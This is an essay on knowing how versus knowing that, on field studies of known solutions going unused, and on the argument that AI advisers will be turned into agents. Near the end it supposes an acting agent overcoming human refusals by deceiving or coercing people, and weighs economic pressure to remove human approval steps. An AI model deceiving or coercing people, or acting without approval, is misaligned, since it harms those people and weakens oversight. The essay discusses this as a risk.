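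Carlotta Pavese has given the clearest account of what a practical way of thinking might be. She compares it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the machine can already perform and specifies how to combine them. Similarly, a beginner who can't follow a recipe that says to make a roux may be able to follow one that says to melt butter, add flour and stir, because he can already do each of those things. On her view, thinking of a task practically means representing it through instructions one can execute. This removes the obscurity but makes practical thinking depend on ability again, because anyone who represents the whole task in this way is able to perform it.

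Intellectualism still differs from the view that knowing how is nothing but ability, as Katherine Hawley's example of Susie shows. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but Susie taps her cigarette packet without noticing whenever she smokes, and the tapping annoys him intensely. She can annoy Joe whenever she tries, but it would be odd to say she knows how to, since she has no idea what works. Intellectualists infer that a person who knows how to do something must also know something about the means. Both sides can accept the example, but they still disagree about whether that knowledge is of the same kind as knowing that Turin is in Italy.

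### The instructor and the pianist

Stanley and Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it, and they offered two cases of people who have the knowledge without the ability. In one, a ski instructor knows how to perform a complex stunt but can't do it herself. In the other, a master pianist who loses both arms in a car accident still knows how to play.

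John Bengson and Marc Moffett added detail to the ski instructor example. Their instructor, Pat, has taught ski stunts for twenty years and is considered the best at teaching them. Some of his students have competed in the Olympics. Pat skis well but has never been able to do the stunts himself. If a novice came into the lodge and asked who knew how to do the stunts, an employee could naturally point to Pat.

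Bengson and Moffett also discuss knowing how to do a quintuple salchow, a figure-skating jump with five full turns that no skater they knew of had ever landed. But they accept that some know-how requires ability. For example, anyone who knows how to find the next whole number after a given one can presumably find it. They deny that the nature of knowing how fully explains the difference between the two kinds of case. An obvious further factor is how much the task demands beyond understanding. Someone who understands how to find the next number has very little left to do, while a skater who understands a jump still has to perform it.

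Barker argues that neither the instructor nor the pianist shows what Stanley and Williamson thought. "Pat knows how to do the stunts" can mean that he knows how *one* does them or that he knows how *he himself* could do them. Stanley and Williamson's definition concerns what Pat himself could do. If severe arthritis prevents him from doing the stunts, there is no way for him to do them, and so no such way for him to know. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, had drawn the same distinction between knowing how jumping is done and knowing how to jump.

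Bengson and Moffett tried to answer this by comparing Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who has studied which muscles a skier must contract, and when. They expect readers to feel that Albert knows only how one does the stunts, while Pat knows how to do them. They explain the difference by saying that Pat's mental state could guide somebody in doing the stunts, even though it can't guide Pat. Barker replies that Albert's knowledge could guide a skier too. People who think Pat knows more may be imagining that he would come closer to succeeding, or confusing knowing how to do a stunt with knowing how to teach it.

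Barker, by contrast, holds that the pianist who lost her hands still has the ability to play and has lost only the means to exercise it. If a miracle restored her hands, she would play. Similarly, a pastry chef who has run out of butter can't make laminated dough today, but she still has the general ability to make it.

This is more convincing for the pianist than for Pat, because she once had the skill and her brain may retain much of what she gained from years of practice. Treating missing arms like missing butter does stretch the comparison, though, since a pianist with prosthetic hands would have to learn how to use them, so some of her ability seems to have gone with the arms. Barker's dilemma is hard to escape in Pat's case, because either he knows only how the stunts are done or he has an unexercised ability hidden by his arthritis.

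### How people use the words

Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright tested the instructor case in a 2009 survey of 190 people. Barker reports that 81% judged that Pat knows how to do the stunts but is unable to do them. Intellectualists have cited the result as evidence that ordinary speakers don't think knowing how requires ability. But a participant who took "knows how to do the stunts" to mean "knows how one does them" would have given the same answer.

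Harmon and Horne (2016), in *Evidence for anti-intellectualism about know-how from a sentence recognition task*, later tested which sentences people recognised and drew the opposite conclusion, that knowing how to do something is not a kind of factual knowledge. Gonnerman, Mortensen and Robbins (2021), in *Knowing How as a Philosophical Hybrid*, report four studies suggesting that the ordinary concept of knowing how combines features of both theories.

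Mizumoto, Tsugita and Izumi (2020) told English and Japanese speakers about Tom, a student who has never skied but has read a beginner's book from cover to cover and repeatedly watched videos. Only 18% of English speakers said that Tom knows how to ski, compared with 58% of Japanese speakers. The story mentioned that Tom was good at sports, which might have suggested that he could already ski. In a repeat without that sentence, the gap was wider, at 19% compared with 68%.

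In a second story, a boy named Ken sings badly until his father has a surgeon operate on him while Ken is asleep. Ken then sings perfectly, to his surprise. 70% of English speakers said Ken knew how to sing well, but no more than 22% of Japanese speakers did. The Japanese answers fit intellectualism better in both stories, since Tom has the facts without the ability and Ken has the ability without the facts.

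Most of the English speakers surveyed said that Pat knows how to do his stunts, and most denied that Tom knows how to ski, though Pat can't do the stunts and Tom can't ski. Pat's two decades of experience and successful students may explain the difference. The comparison is rough because different researchers ran the two surveys and asked different questions.

Luck also matters to people's judgements. In an example by the philosopher Yuri Cath, Charlie looks up how to change a light bulb in a manual. The manual's author, who held a grudge, had filled it with false instructions, but by chance the page on light bulbs is correct. Most philosophers would deny that Charlie *knows that* the instructions are right, because he was merely lucky. Cath thinks Charlie still knows how to change a bulb, which would mean that knowing how is different from knowing facts. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and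 Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) reports experiments in which luck did seem to undermine knowing how, as intellectualism predicts.

Surveys like these show how people use a phrase, and Japanese and English speakers evidently use theirs differently. But a skier's brain presumably works the same way whichever language the skier speaks. Finding out whether practice adds to the facts a person knows requires studying people who are learning something.

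### The patient who forgot his practice

Surgeons removed parts of both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M., including the hippocampus, to relieve his severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that she had him trace a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. The reflection makes the hand go the wrong way at first. H.M. got better over ten trials, although he could not remember having practised.

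Psychologists commonly distinguish declarative memory, which holds facts that people can state, from procedural memory, which holds skills such as typing. H.M.'s drawing improved even though his declarative memory apparently gained nothing from one trial to the next, so the improvement did not come from a fact stored there. *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) uses the case as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson's definition.

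Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer replied in 2013 that H.M. couldn't start tracing the star until somebody explained the task to him, which they had to do each time. They conclude that having a motor skill requires knowing facts. They seem to accept that this knowledge isn't enough on its own, and they treat H.M.'s improvement with practice as finer control of movement, not more knowledge.

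They are right that H.M. needed the instructions, but the instructions can't explain why he improved, since he presumably heard much the same words before the last trial as before the first. An intellectualist could reply that practice gave him knowledge that nobody can state, and Pavese argues roughly this. She counts the brain's representations of movements as practical representations, even though they contain no concepts. Whether to call them knowledge is partly a choice about words. But the case shows that a skill can improve while the facts a person can report stay the same. This matters for teaching, because H.M. needed the instructions to start but improved by tracing.

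### A safe with a four-digit code

Logicians have a compact way to express part of the dispute. They write K for "she knows that", ∃ for "there is" and π for a plan. Suppose Ann faces a locked safe with a four-digit code that she doesn't know. Two statements about her look alike:

K∃π: Ann knows that there is a plan that opens the safe.

∃πK: There is a plan that Ann knows opens the safe.

K∃π is true. Whatever the code is, dialling it would work, so Ann can be certain that one of the 10,000 plans from "dial 0000" to "dial 9999" will open the safe. But ∃πK is false, because no single code works in all 10,000 situations she might be in. If a colleague tells her that the code is 7391, only one of those situations remains possible, and "dial 7391" works in it, so that one fact was all she lacked. Stanley and Williamson's definition also has the form ∃πK, since it requires a particular way of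 riding that Hannah knows to be a way for her to ride.

Yanjing Wang, a logician at Peking University, built a formal system around this idea in *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015). His formula Kh(p, q) means that an agent knows how to bring about q, given p. It is true if a single sequence of actions would do the job in every situation where p holds. The agent must be able to carry out each action when its turn comes, whatever the earlier ones have led to, and the sequence must always end with q true. One of his axioms is that such knowledge can be chained:

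If Kh(p, r) and Kh(r, q), then Kh(p, q).

If Ann knows how to open a locked safe and how to take the documents out of an open one, then she knows how to get the documents out of a locked safe, by opening it and then taking them out.

The condition that Ann can carry out every step matters even if nobody tells her the code. Suppose the safe allows unlimited attempts and stays open once she has entered the right code. She can then dial 0000, 0001, 0002 and so on, and at five seconds a try she is sure to open it in under 14 hours. She therefore knew how to open the safe all along. If the safe locks for good after three wrong codes, she usually can't carry out the fourth step, so she doesn't know how to open it.

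Suppose Ben knows the code but has such bad arthritis that he can't turn the dial. Wang designed his models to represent what an agent knows about his own abilities. Ben's model has no dialling action, so Kh(locked, open) is false, although he knows as much about the safe as Ann does. A logician could instead put his daughter's actions into the model. The formula would then be true, because Ben knows a sequence that would open the safe if she carried it out. This is Barker's distinction between what one could do and what he himself could do. The logic is compatible with either as the meaning of "knowing how", so whoever builds the model decides between them by choosing whose actions to include. For an adviser, the relevant actions are those of the person who asked for advice.

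The formula also fits the idea that the pianist keeps her ability when she loses the means to use it. Let p be "she has hands" and q be "she plays the sonata". Kh(p, q) concerns the situations in which she has hands, whether or not she actually has them, so it can still be true of her after the accident.

Trying every code is an exhaustive search, and chess has one too. The search lists every possible position and marks those where the game is over as won, lost or drawn. It then works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and it is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. When no more positions can be marked, the rest are draws. The completed list would give a perfect move in every position.

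A good teacher could explain this method in ten minutes, but nobody can carry it out. The computer scientist John Tromp estimates that chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions. A computer that processed a billion billion of them per second would need about a billion times the age of the universe.

Bengson and Moffett have a similar example. Louis, a mathematician, knows an algorithm for finding any digit of π but could never reach one that is far enough along. They think he knows how to find that digit but is unable to. Barker thinks he has the ability and can even start to exercise it, but will never finish. On Barker's view, a person can have an ability that will never produce a result. Wang's definition allows something similar because it puts no limit on the length of a plan.

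The exhaustive method is useless to somebody with a match on Saturday, and a few fallible maxims about pawns and open files would help more. Under the teach-or-research claim, perfect chess counts as a problem with a known solution, yet everyone could learn that solution and play no better, because players lack the computing power to execute it.

### Teaching by words alone

The philosopher Ted Poston has argued that knowing how is not knowledge of facts, because we can't learn how to do something just by believing what someone tells us. John can learn where Turin is by believing Mark, but he can't learn to swim that way. Intellectualists reply that some knowledge of facts is equally hard to pass on by telling someone. An eyewitness to a murder knows who did it in a way that the jury can't acquire by listening to her, but what she knows is still a fact.

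Ryle and intellectualists such as Pavese agree that learning to swim takes practice, but they disagree about what a lecture on swimming leaves out. For Ryle, it leaves out the practice itself, meaning exercises guided by criticism and examples. He distinguished this from the drill that teaches a circus seal its tricks, since a recruit who learns to read maps also learns what counts as a mistake and how to correct it, and can go on to teach himself. Maxims are useful to such a learner for a while, and Ryle called them "banisters for toddlers". For Pavese, the lecture leaves out a practical grasp of the facts, which the learner gains gradually as practice enables the learner to carry out more of the steps.

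Words alone are sometimes enough, and intellectualists emphasise these cases. A person who has never changed a light bulb can read a reliable manual and then change one. Pavese's comparison with programs explains why, since the reader can already grip, turn and pull. Ryle could answer that the reader also has to recognise the fitting in the diagram as the one on the ceiling, and that reading the manual doesn't give her this ability. If the manual added a sentence about how to recognise fittings, she would still have to apply that sentence, just as Carroll's pupil still had to apply each added premise.

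Together, the two accounts suggest that written instructions should be enough when the learner can already perform every step and can tell when each one is due. A pupil who can read and add meets both conditions for long multiplication. A beginner on a bicycle may be able to turn the handlebar either way, but can't yet feel when to turn it or by how much. Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins asked how far experts could put that feeling into words.

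Ryle applied his view to research as well as sport, counting mathematics and scientific method among the skills that experts can demonstrate but not put into words. If he was right, scientists will not learn how to get good results, or how to recognise bad ones, just by receiving many good results from an adviser.

He did not think advisers had to be able to do what they advise. "Sometimes a man might give good advice who did not know how to behave", he wrote, and people who behave well may advise badly. Advising has its own requirements, which he listed as "ability to abstract, ability to express and ability to impress". Pat evidently has all three. He can't do the stunts himself, but his best students can because he told them what to practise and they practised it.

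## Why known solutions go unused

Pat's students wanted to learn his stunts, and they had skis, snow and time to practise. People who study government programmes tend to think that this combination of motivation and means is rare. On the implementation view, somebody often already knows a workable answer, but the people who would have to use it gain nothing by it, lack the means, or can't agree on who should do what.

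Many plans are abandoned before anyone tries them, so any account of failed implementation has to define when implementation begins. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975), in *The Policy Implementation Process*, count from the moment when a government has set its goals and committed the funds. By this definition, a jobs programme that a legislature votes down is not a failure of implementation, but one that is passed and funded and still produces no jobs may be.

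Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973) made famous a federal jobs project that stalled in Oakland, California, in the late 1960s. The US Economic Development Administration wanted to create permanent jobs for minority workers. It would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company would move in, expand and hire the workers. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the case, the money was available, local people seemed to favour the project and there was little conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", such as the need to maintain agreements after people had made them.

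### Seventy agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the project needed. Suppose each has the same chance p of coming off, and that they are independent. The chance that all of them come off is p multiplied by itself 70 times:

chance of success = p^70

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Failure becomes likelier than success at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 49% | the 69th agreement |
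| 95% | 3% | the 14th |
| 90% | 0.06% | the 7th |

An official who was 95% sure that each party would agree would naturally feel confident about the project as a whole, and would be wrong. For a 90% chance that all of them agree, each agreement would have to be about 99.85% certain.

The 3% figure assumes that the parties decide independently, meaning that one party's answer doesn't help predict another's. In a real city the parties watch each other. If 69 of them would sign anything the mayor had signed, the chance that all 70 sign would be the mayor's 95%. Connections between the parties can also lower the chance. Suppose each party refuses in 5% of possible circumstances, and no two ever refuse in the same circumstances because pleasing one always means annoying another. With twenty such parties, somebody always refuses. A 95% chance per party is therefore compatible with any overall chance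 from 0 to 95%.

The multiplication also counts the first refusal as final. If officials go back once to each party that refuses, and the party again has a 95% chance of agreeing, its overall chance of agreeing is 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%. The chance of getting all 70 agreements then rises from 3% to 84%. Officials can also bundle the agreements. If there are seven packages and each has a 95% chance of being accepted, the chance of getting all seven accepted is about 70%.

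But going back takes time. If agreements are reached one after another and each takes three weeks, 70 of them take four years even if nobody refuses. Delay fits the Oakland case better than a veto does, since there was so little open opposition. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* describes a first attempt to model the case as a process over time, which seems more promising than a single multiplication. The 49% and 3% figures are a useful warning about long chains of steps, but they are not estimates of how often government programmes fail.

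Still, the warning applies to advice. An adviser may correctly identify the best available plan, but that plan may have 70 steps, each controlled by someone who never asked for the advice. Knowing more about hangars would not have made any of those people reply to letters sooner.

### A treatment that providers know and don't prescribe

We can't tell from Oakland alone which obstacle mattered most. To find out, researchers have to remove obstacles one at a time and see what changes. Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) did this in *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?*, which studied the use of oral rehydration salts (ORS), a cheap powder that a parent dissolves in clean water. Diarrhoea kills nearly 500,000 young children a year. They note that ORS would save almost all of these children, yet nearly half of cases worldwide go without it. Most health-care providers in developing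 countries know that ORS is the right treatment, but few prescribe it. Researchers call this a know-do gap, a measured difference between what people show they know and what they do.

The team sent actors to providers in the Indian states of Bihar and Karnataka to pose as people seeking treatment for a child. Some of the actors said they wanted ORS. Some made clear that they would buy the medicine elsewhere, which removed the provider's financial reason to sell a more expensive drug. The team also gave providers in a randomly chosen half of the towns a six-week supply of ORS so that they wouldn't run out.

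Wagner and colleagues report that asking for oral rehydration salts (ORS) had the largest effect, raising prescribing by 27 percentage points. The free supply raised it by 6.8 points. Removing the financial incentive had no effect on average, though it raised prescribing by 9 points at pharmacies.

These effects alone don't show how much of the under-prescribing each obstacle explains, because an obstacle can have a large effect but rarely arise. One that cuts prescribing by 30 points but arises at one visit in ten lowers the overall rate by only 3 points. Wagner's registration of the trial sets out a second step, which combines each effect with a survey of how common the obstacle is. On that calculation, providers' belief that patients don't want ORS explains 42% of the under-prescribing. Stock-outs explain 6% and financial incentives 5%, which leaves 47% unexplained.

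So a good part of this gap between knowledge and action comes from not knowing something else. The providers knew the medicine but misjudged what their customers wanted, though perhaps not by much. Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley (2013), in *Treatment of diarrhea in young children*, surveyed more than 2,000 caregivers in India and Kenya, who generally thought highly of ORS. But when 404 of the Indian caregivers ranked medicines by strength, 62% put antibiotics first and only 23% put ORS first. A provider who expects a worried father to want the strongest medicine available may often be right.

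Either way, advice could help. A poster could tell parents to ask for ORS, and the 27-point difference suggests that providers would respond to parents who did, though the trial did not test whether parents would follow the advice. Supplies mattered much less than one might have guessed from the hospitals without a working place to clean hands. Automatically reordering ORS before it ran out would have removed only a small part of the problem in these two states.

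### A better die that cutters had reason to dislike

Firms that want to make money should adopt a free improvement quickly. Sialkot, Pakistan, has a cluster of firms that make footballs. A traditional ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Regular pentagons don't fit together without gaps, so some of the sheet is wasted. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a way of cutting that wasted less and gave it to a random selection of the firms (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017).

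Nearly all the football makers stood to gain from the technology, even after counting the costs. Fifteen months later few of them were using it, which Atkin and colleagues call puzzling. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of this kind, reports in its summary *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* that the skill of workers or managers, the size of the firm and the quality of its footballs did not explain the pattern.

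The economists suspected that the problem was how firms paid their cutters and printers. Most of these workers earned a fixed sum per piece, so they gained nothing from saving material, and the new die slowed them down at first. A hypothetical cutter whose output fell from 1,000 pieces a day to 900 would lose a tenth of his income while his employer kept the savings. Owners would also ask these workers whether the die was any good, and some workers told them it wasn't.

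To test this explanation, the economists ran a second experiment among firms that already had the die. They offered one cutter and one printer in each firm a single payment of about a month's earnings if they showed the owner they could use the new method. Adoption rose significantly. The payment was small for the firm, and firms did not have to change their piece-rate system.

This is probably the clearest evidence that motive can keep a known solution out of use. But the experiment also changed what owners knew, because an owner whose cutter had told him the die was useless now watched the same cutter use it well. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of paying the worker from the effect of informing the owner, and the two go together in any case. Amit Khandelwal, one of the economists, similarly says in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that owners who want the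 truth about a technology may need to give their workers a share of its benefits.

An adviser might have done better by asking how the cutters were paid than by only telling the owners about the savings. The first experiment had already given owners that information, along with the die.

### One contract, two employers

In Kenya, whether a programme worked seems to have depended on who ran it. The country had too few teachers, and earlier trials elsewhere had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short, renewable contracts. These teachers cost less than civil servants and have a reason to work hard, because a school can decline to renew their contracts. In 2009 the government announced a national programme, and Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) evaluated its pilot in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*.

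A trial randomly assigned 192 government primary schools to three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher, the Ministry of Education ran a contract-teacher programme in the second, and the charity World Vision ran it in the third. The contracts had the same terms under both employers. After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools without the programme, enough to lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In the ministry's schools, the gain was 0.02 standard deviations, effectively zero.

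Those figures adjust for how well each school's pupils did before the programme. Without that adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference between them could easily be chance. The adjustment matters because the ministry's schools happened to start somewhat ahead, so staying ahead would not show that the programme had worked. Bold and colleagues checked for errors in the draw and the tests, found nothing worrying and prefer the adjusted figures. They are probably right to, but the contrast between the charity and the government is less certain than 0.18 against zero suggests.

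Their explanations for it are more tentative. Before the pilot ended, political pressure from outside the ministry led it to hire 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, and in September 2011 the government made them permanent. The agreement did not formally cover the teachers in the experiment, but those who worked for the ministry could see what was happening and may have stopped believing that their jobs depended on good work. The ministry also paid its contract teachers later and visited its schools less often than the charity did. Late pay was associated with smaller gains in test scores, but fewer visits were not.

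The economists had also varied the contract. Gains were largest, at about 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers received the higher of two salaries and the researchers had trained the school's management committee, which includes parents, to monitor the teachers. This estimate comes from only 16 schools, so the true figure could be much lower. The government did not adopt that version for the national programme. It hired the 18,000 teachers four months into the pilot, a year before anyone tested the pupils, so it could hardly have used the results.

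Governments sometimes carry out programmes that charities tried first, and Bold and colleagues mention large deworming campaigns as an example. Deworming doesn't threaten anybody's job, but hiring contract teachers threatened the terms on which every other teacher worked. A union could overlook the contract teacher programme in 64 schools, but had reason to fight it once it reached 18,000 classrooms.

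### Where advice worked, and where it was hard to copy

Sometimes people do lack advice. Before a trial in large Indian textile firms, many mills lacked practices that are routine elsewhere. Economists gave every plant a month-long diagnosis of what it could improve, and gave a randomly chosen group four more months of free consulting to help make the changes. They reported in 2013 that productivity in this group rose by 17% in the first year, because quality and efficiency improved and stocks of material shrank. Within three years these firms had opened more plants. The economists concluded that the firms had not adopted such profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information.

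That result supports the idea that people need only learn the answer, but the successful plants got much more than an answer. All the plants received a diagnosis of their problems, but only the successful group also had consultants on the factory floor for months, helping managers carry out the recommendations. An AI that only writes an excellent diagnosis would be giving the kind of help that the comparison plants got.

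The improvement also faded. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), returned nine years after the trial and found that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Their managers had often left, or the directors had no time. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm, but few had spread between firms. A large gap still remained between plants that had received the consulting and plants that had not, which David McKenzie, one of the economists, puts at 19.7 percentage points in a World Bank blog post. A director who drops a profitable routine because the manager who ran it has left still seems to know about the routine.

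Hospitals in Michigan and England received nearly identical advice on preventing infections from central lines, tubes that doctors put into a large vein and that bacteria can follow into the blood. The Keystone project in Michigan promoted five practices in over 100 intensive care units: washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile drapes, preferring a site below the collarbone, and promptly removing lines that were no longer needed. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central line use, and many people credited the checklist of these practices.

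England then ran a programme called Matching Michigan from 2009 to 2011, by the end of which the rate in 215 adult units had fallen to 1.48. Bion and colleagues (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, concluded that the decline was probably part of a wider trend. The units had joined in four waves, and those still waiting to join were improving just as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients picked up outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were falling too. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* adds that units varied a good deal in how they detected and reported infections, so some of the fall could be due to a change in how they were counted.

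For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part in the programme, to find out why it had added so little. Staff in one of the 17 said the programme had transformed their care. In five it had reinforced improvements already under way, and in the other 11 staff gave it little credit. Much of the reason is that staff were already acting on what they knew. The practices had been national policy since 2007, and the first English units began at a rate of 3.7, less than half of Michigan's. One consultant said the only change for his unit was wearing a hat. In another unit, somebody had replaced the programme's name on a file with "Exceeding Michigan".

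Other units do resemble the Portuguese hospital where staff knew more about hand hygiene than they practised. A junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves for protection because a senior colleague did the same and allowed no other way. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that a nurse or doctor should go through the checklist while inserting the line, and staff in only two always did so. Good information about their own results didn't reliably help either. Staff in some units were shocked to learn that their infection rate was high and changed their practice, but staff elsewhere dismissed the figures as poor data.

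The unit that changed most had a young consultant who insisted that the rules applied to him. He had a senior nurse watch each insertion and encouraged her to interrupt, even when a consultant was doing it. A page of advice describing this practice can't make a nurse feel safe interrupting her boss.

Michigan may have had more of this. Its units met every six months, kept in touch by telephone and came to see preventing infections as a shared goal. English units sent staff to two training events, and most never met again. These explanations are educated guesses, because researchers worked them out after Keystone had succeeded. The original study also had no comparison group, though a later randomised trial in other hospitals found that the programme improved on the general trend. If the guesses are right, England copied the parts of the programme that were easy to write down.

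### Is every failure a lack of knowledge?

Someone who claims that every problem calls for either teaching or research can accept nearly all of this. Their best reply is that how to treat a dehydrated child and how a government can get providers in Bihar to prescribe the treatment are two problems. Doctors solved the first long ago, but nobody has solved the second, so it calls for research. On this view, it is a mistake to call ORS a known solution to child deaths, because it solves only the first problem.

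On this view the field studies are encouraging, because each investigates an unsolved problem and most made progress. In Sialkot, economists found that a payment of a month's earnings could get a die into use. In Kenya, they found a better contract. Sharon Reynolds, who summarised the Indian trial for the US National Institutes of Health, writes that the three obstacles may account for more than half of the under-prescribing and that researchers still have to identify others. She also quotes Wagner on the need to find ways to change what providers believe about their patients. An AI that never acts could read every such study, identify what the successes have in common and suggest what to try next.

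Even Oakland partly supports the reply. Pressman and Wildavsky thought that the government had picked a poor plan. It subsidised a company's buildings in return for a promise to hire people later, when it could have subsidised the wages of people the company had already hired. If they were right, a better economist would have helped Oakland more than a better administrator. The same goes for Matching Michigan, if its organisers did not know which parts of Keystone had made it succeed.

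The reply is fair whenever somebody can say in advance what knowledge is missing and who would act on it. Such a claim can be wrong. The economists in Sialkot proposed that pay was the obstacle, and if they had been wrong, the payments would have changed nothing. In India, the equally reasonable idea that providers lacked stock turned out to explain very little. An adviser who had found either result without an experiment would have told people something valuable.

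Explaining inaction as ignorance stops being fair when the inaction is the only evidence of ignorance. Suppose every owner in Sialkot reads the study and still pays his cutters nothing extra. The defender can say that the owners don't know how to find the cash, or that nobody knows how to persuade them. If somebody then discovers how to persuade them but doesn't bother to do it, the defender can say that nobody knows how to motivate that person. The defender can always name another missing piece of know-how, just as there was always another fact to consult in Ryle's regress. No observation could count against the claim, because it has become true by definition. Deutsch's view of problems runs the same risk, given how much he counts as knowledge.

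The argument for AI that only advises depends on the claim that people will act on the answer once they have it. If "the answer" is defined to include everything required to make them act, the claim becomes true by definition and can't support a policy. The answer would also include things that no adviser can send. In Sialkot, for example, the researchers paid the cutters a month's earnings. If they had only published the idea of paying them, the die would presumably have gone unused.

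In practice, the extra "how to" questions do end, with a person who is able and willing to take the next step and lacks only the information. The textile owners were fairly close to that position before the trial, and so perhaps is a parent in Bihar who has never heard that she should ask for ORS. The cutter was not, because passing on the truth would have meant losing income.

The reply is weakest where people want incompatible things. Kenya's teachers' union understood the issue of contract teachers. It wanted permanent posts for its members and largely got them. A cleverer strategy might have helped the ministry to win, but the same adviser could have helped the union too. More knowledge may reveal a bargain that suits both sides, which would be a real contribution. Where no such bargain exists, one side can get what it wants only at the other's expense.

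Lack of time is another difficult case for the view that people who fail to act don't know how. The Indian directors who let good practices lapse had seen them work in their own mills. A director with six hours of work and four hours to do it lacks time. One could still say that the directors didn't know how to run a mill in the hours available, and a consultant might have shown them how, but calling the problem ignorance makes it harder to see that hiring a deputy would help.

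### What a system that acts would have added

In Oakland, an AI that acted might have done better than one that only advised. Much of the delay came from work that a tireless clerk could have sped up, and asking again after each refusal raised the chance of success from 3% to 84% in the arithmetic above. An agent can ask again within a minute. In Kenya, an agent with access to the payroll could have paid the ministry's teachers on time. An adviser could draft the letters and flag the late salaries, but somebody would have to act on its advice 70 times, and the evidence from hospitals gives little reason to assume that they always would.

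The larger obstacles in these studies came from what a cutter, a union or a senior consultant was willing to do, and an AI agent has no special power over that. It can offer the cutter a month's earnings only if an owner has let it spend the money, and an owner who has decided to spend it can pay the cutter himself. It can bargain with a union, but so can a well-advised minister. If an agent overcame a refusal that a well-advised person could not, it might well do so by deceiving or coercing somebody, and people proposed AI that only advises because they feared this.

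## The case that an AI adviser will be turned into an agent

Suppose a company builds an AI that only advises, and the advice is excellent. Its customers have a very capable system that waits for them at every step. Gwern and Eliezer Yudkowsky have given economic reasons to expect that customers would soon let it act without waiting. Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have questioned how much protection the waiting gives. For someone who accepts the economic argument but rejects the one about safety, the pressure to build agents would be a reason to restrict them by law.

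### What it costs to wait for a person

Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, to work out how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. Let p be the share of the time that the improved part used to take, and let s be how many times faster it now runs. The whole process then runs S times faster, where

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an insurer takes an hour to settle a claim. Software spends half of that assessing the claim, and a clerk spends the other half reading the assessment and making the payment, so p is 0.5. An AI that assesses claims ten times faster makes S = 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even an AI that needed no time at all would only make S = 1/0.5 = 2, because the clerk would still need half an hour.

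Gwern applies the formula to firms that trade shares in fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in such a firm's decisions, perfect software can at most double its speed, and a rival without the person will get to the trades first. The argument gets stronger as AI improves, because the person takes up a growing share of the time that is left. For the insurer, the figures are:

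| Speed of the AI's part | Time per claim with the clerk | Time without the clerk | Gain from removing the clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As before | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 30.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 101 times faster |

With a gain that large, a firm may accept an AI that is worse than the clerk in most other respects.

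People can also become the less reliable part of the process. In advanced chess, people play each other with the help of chess programs. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used a program to catch blunders. Later, the players were often not grandmasters, and they mostly chose among moves that several programs proposed. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable example for this argument, though, because the programs have complete information about the board and nobody disputes what counts as winning. In other work, a person may have information that the program lacks, such as a claims clerk who knows that a river flooded the customer's street last week.

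Karnofsky had said that every program he knew of worked essentially like Google Maps. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that people notice the programs that consult them and overlook the rest. Computers move data around their memory and cars change their fuel mix without the user's approval, because asking for it would rarely be worth the interruption. Customers also mostly want results. A motorist wants to arrive, and good directions are a substitute for being taken there. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that AI companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

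Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always choose to only report. Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn, which matters more for research than for running an insurance office. The first argument is about capability, but a buyer also has to pay for the system's mistakes, and a system that is free to act can make more kinds of mistake than one that isn't.

Amdahl's law only concerns time, which matters much more to some firms than to others. A share trader loses money with each millisecond of delay, but a patient with acne can wait until the afternoon. Removing the approvals also doesn't speed up the other slow steps, such as concrete setting or a union reaching a decision. And one person can often supervise several systems at once. If each needs five minutes of attention an hour, a clerk can supervise twelve, so the firm can expand a great deal before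 it has any reason to remove her.

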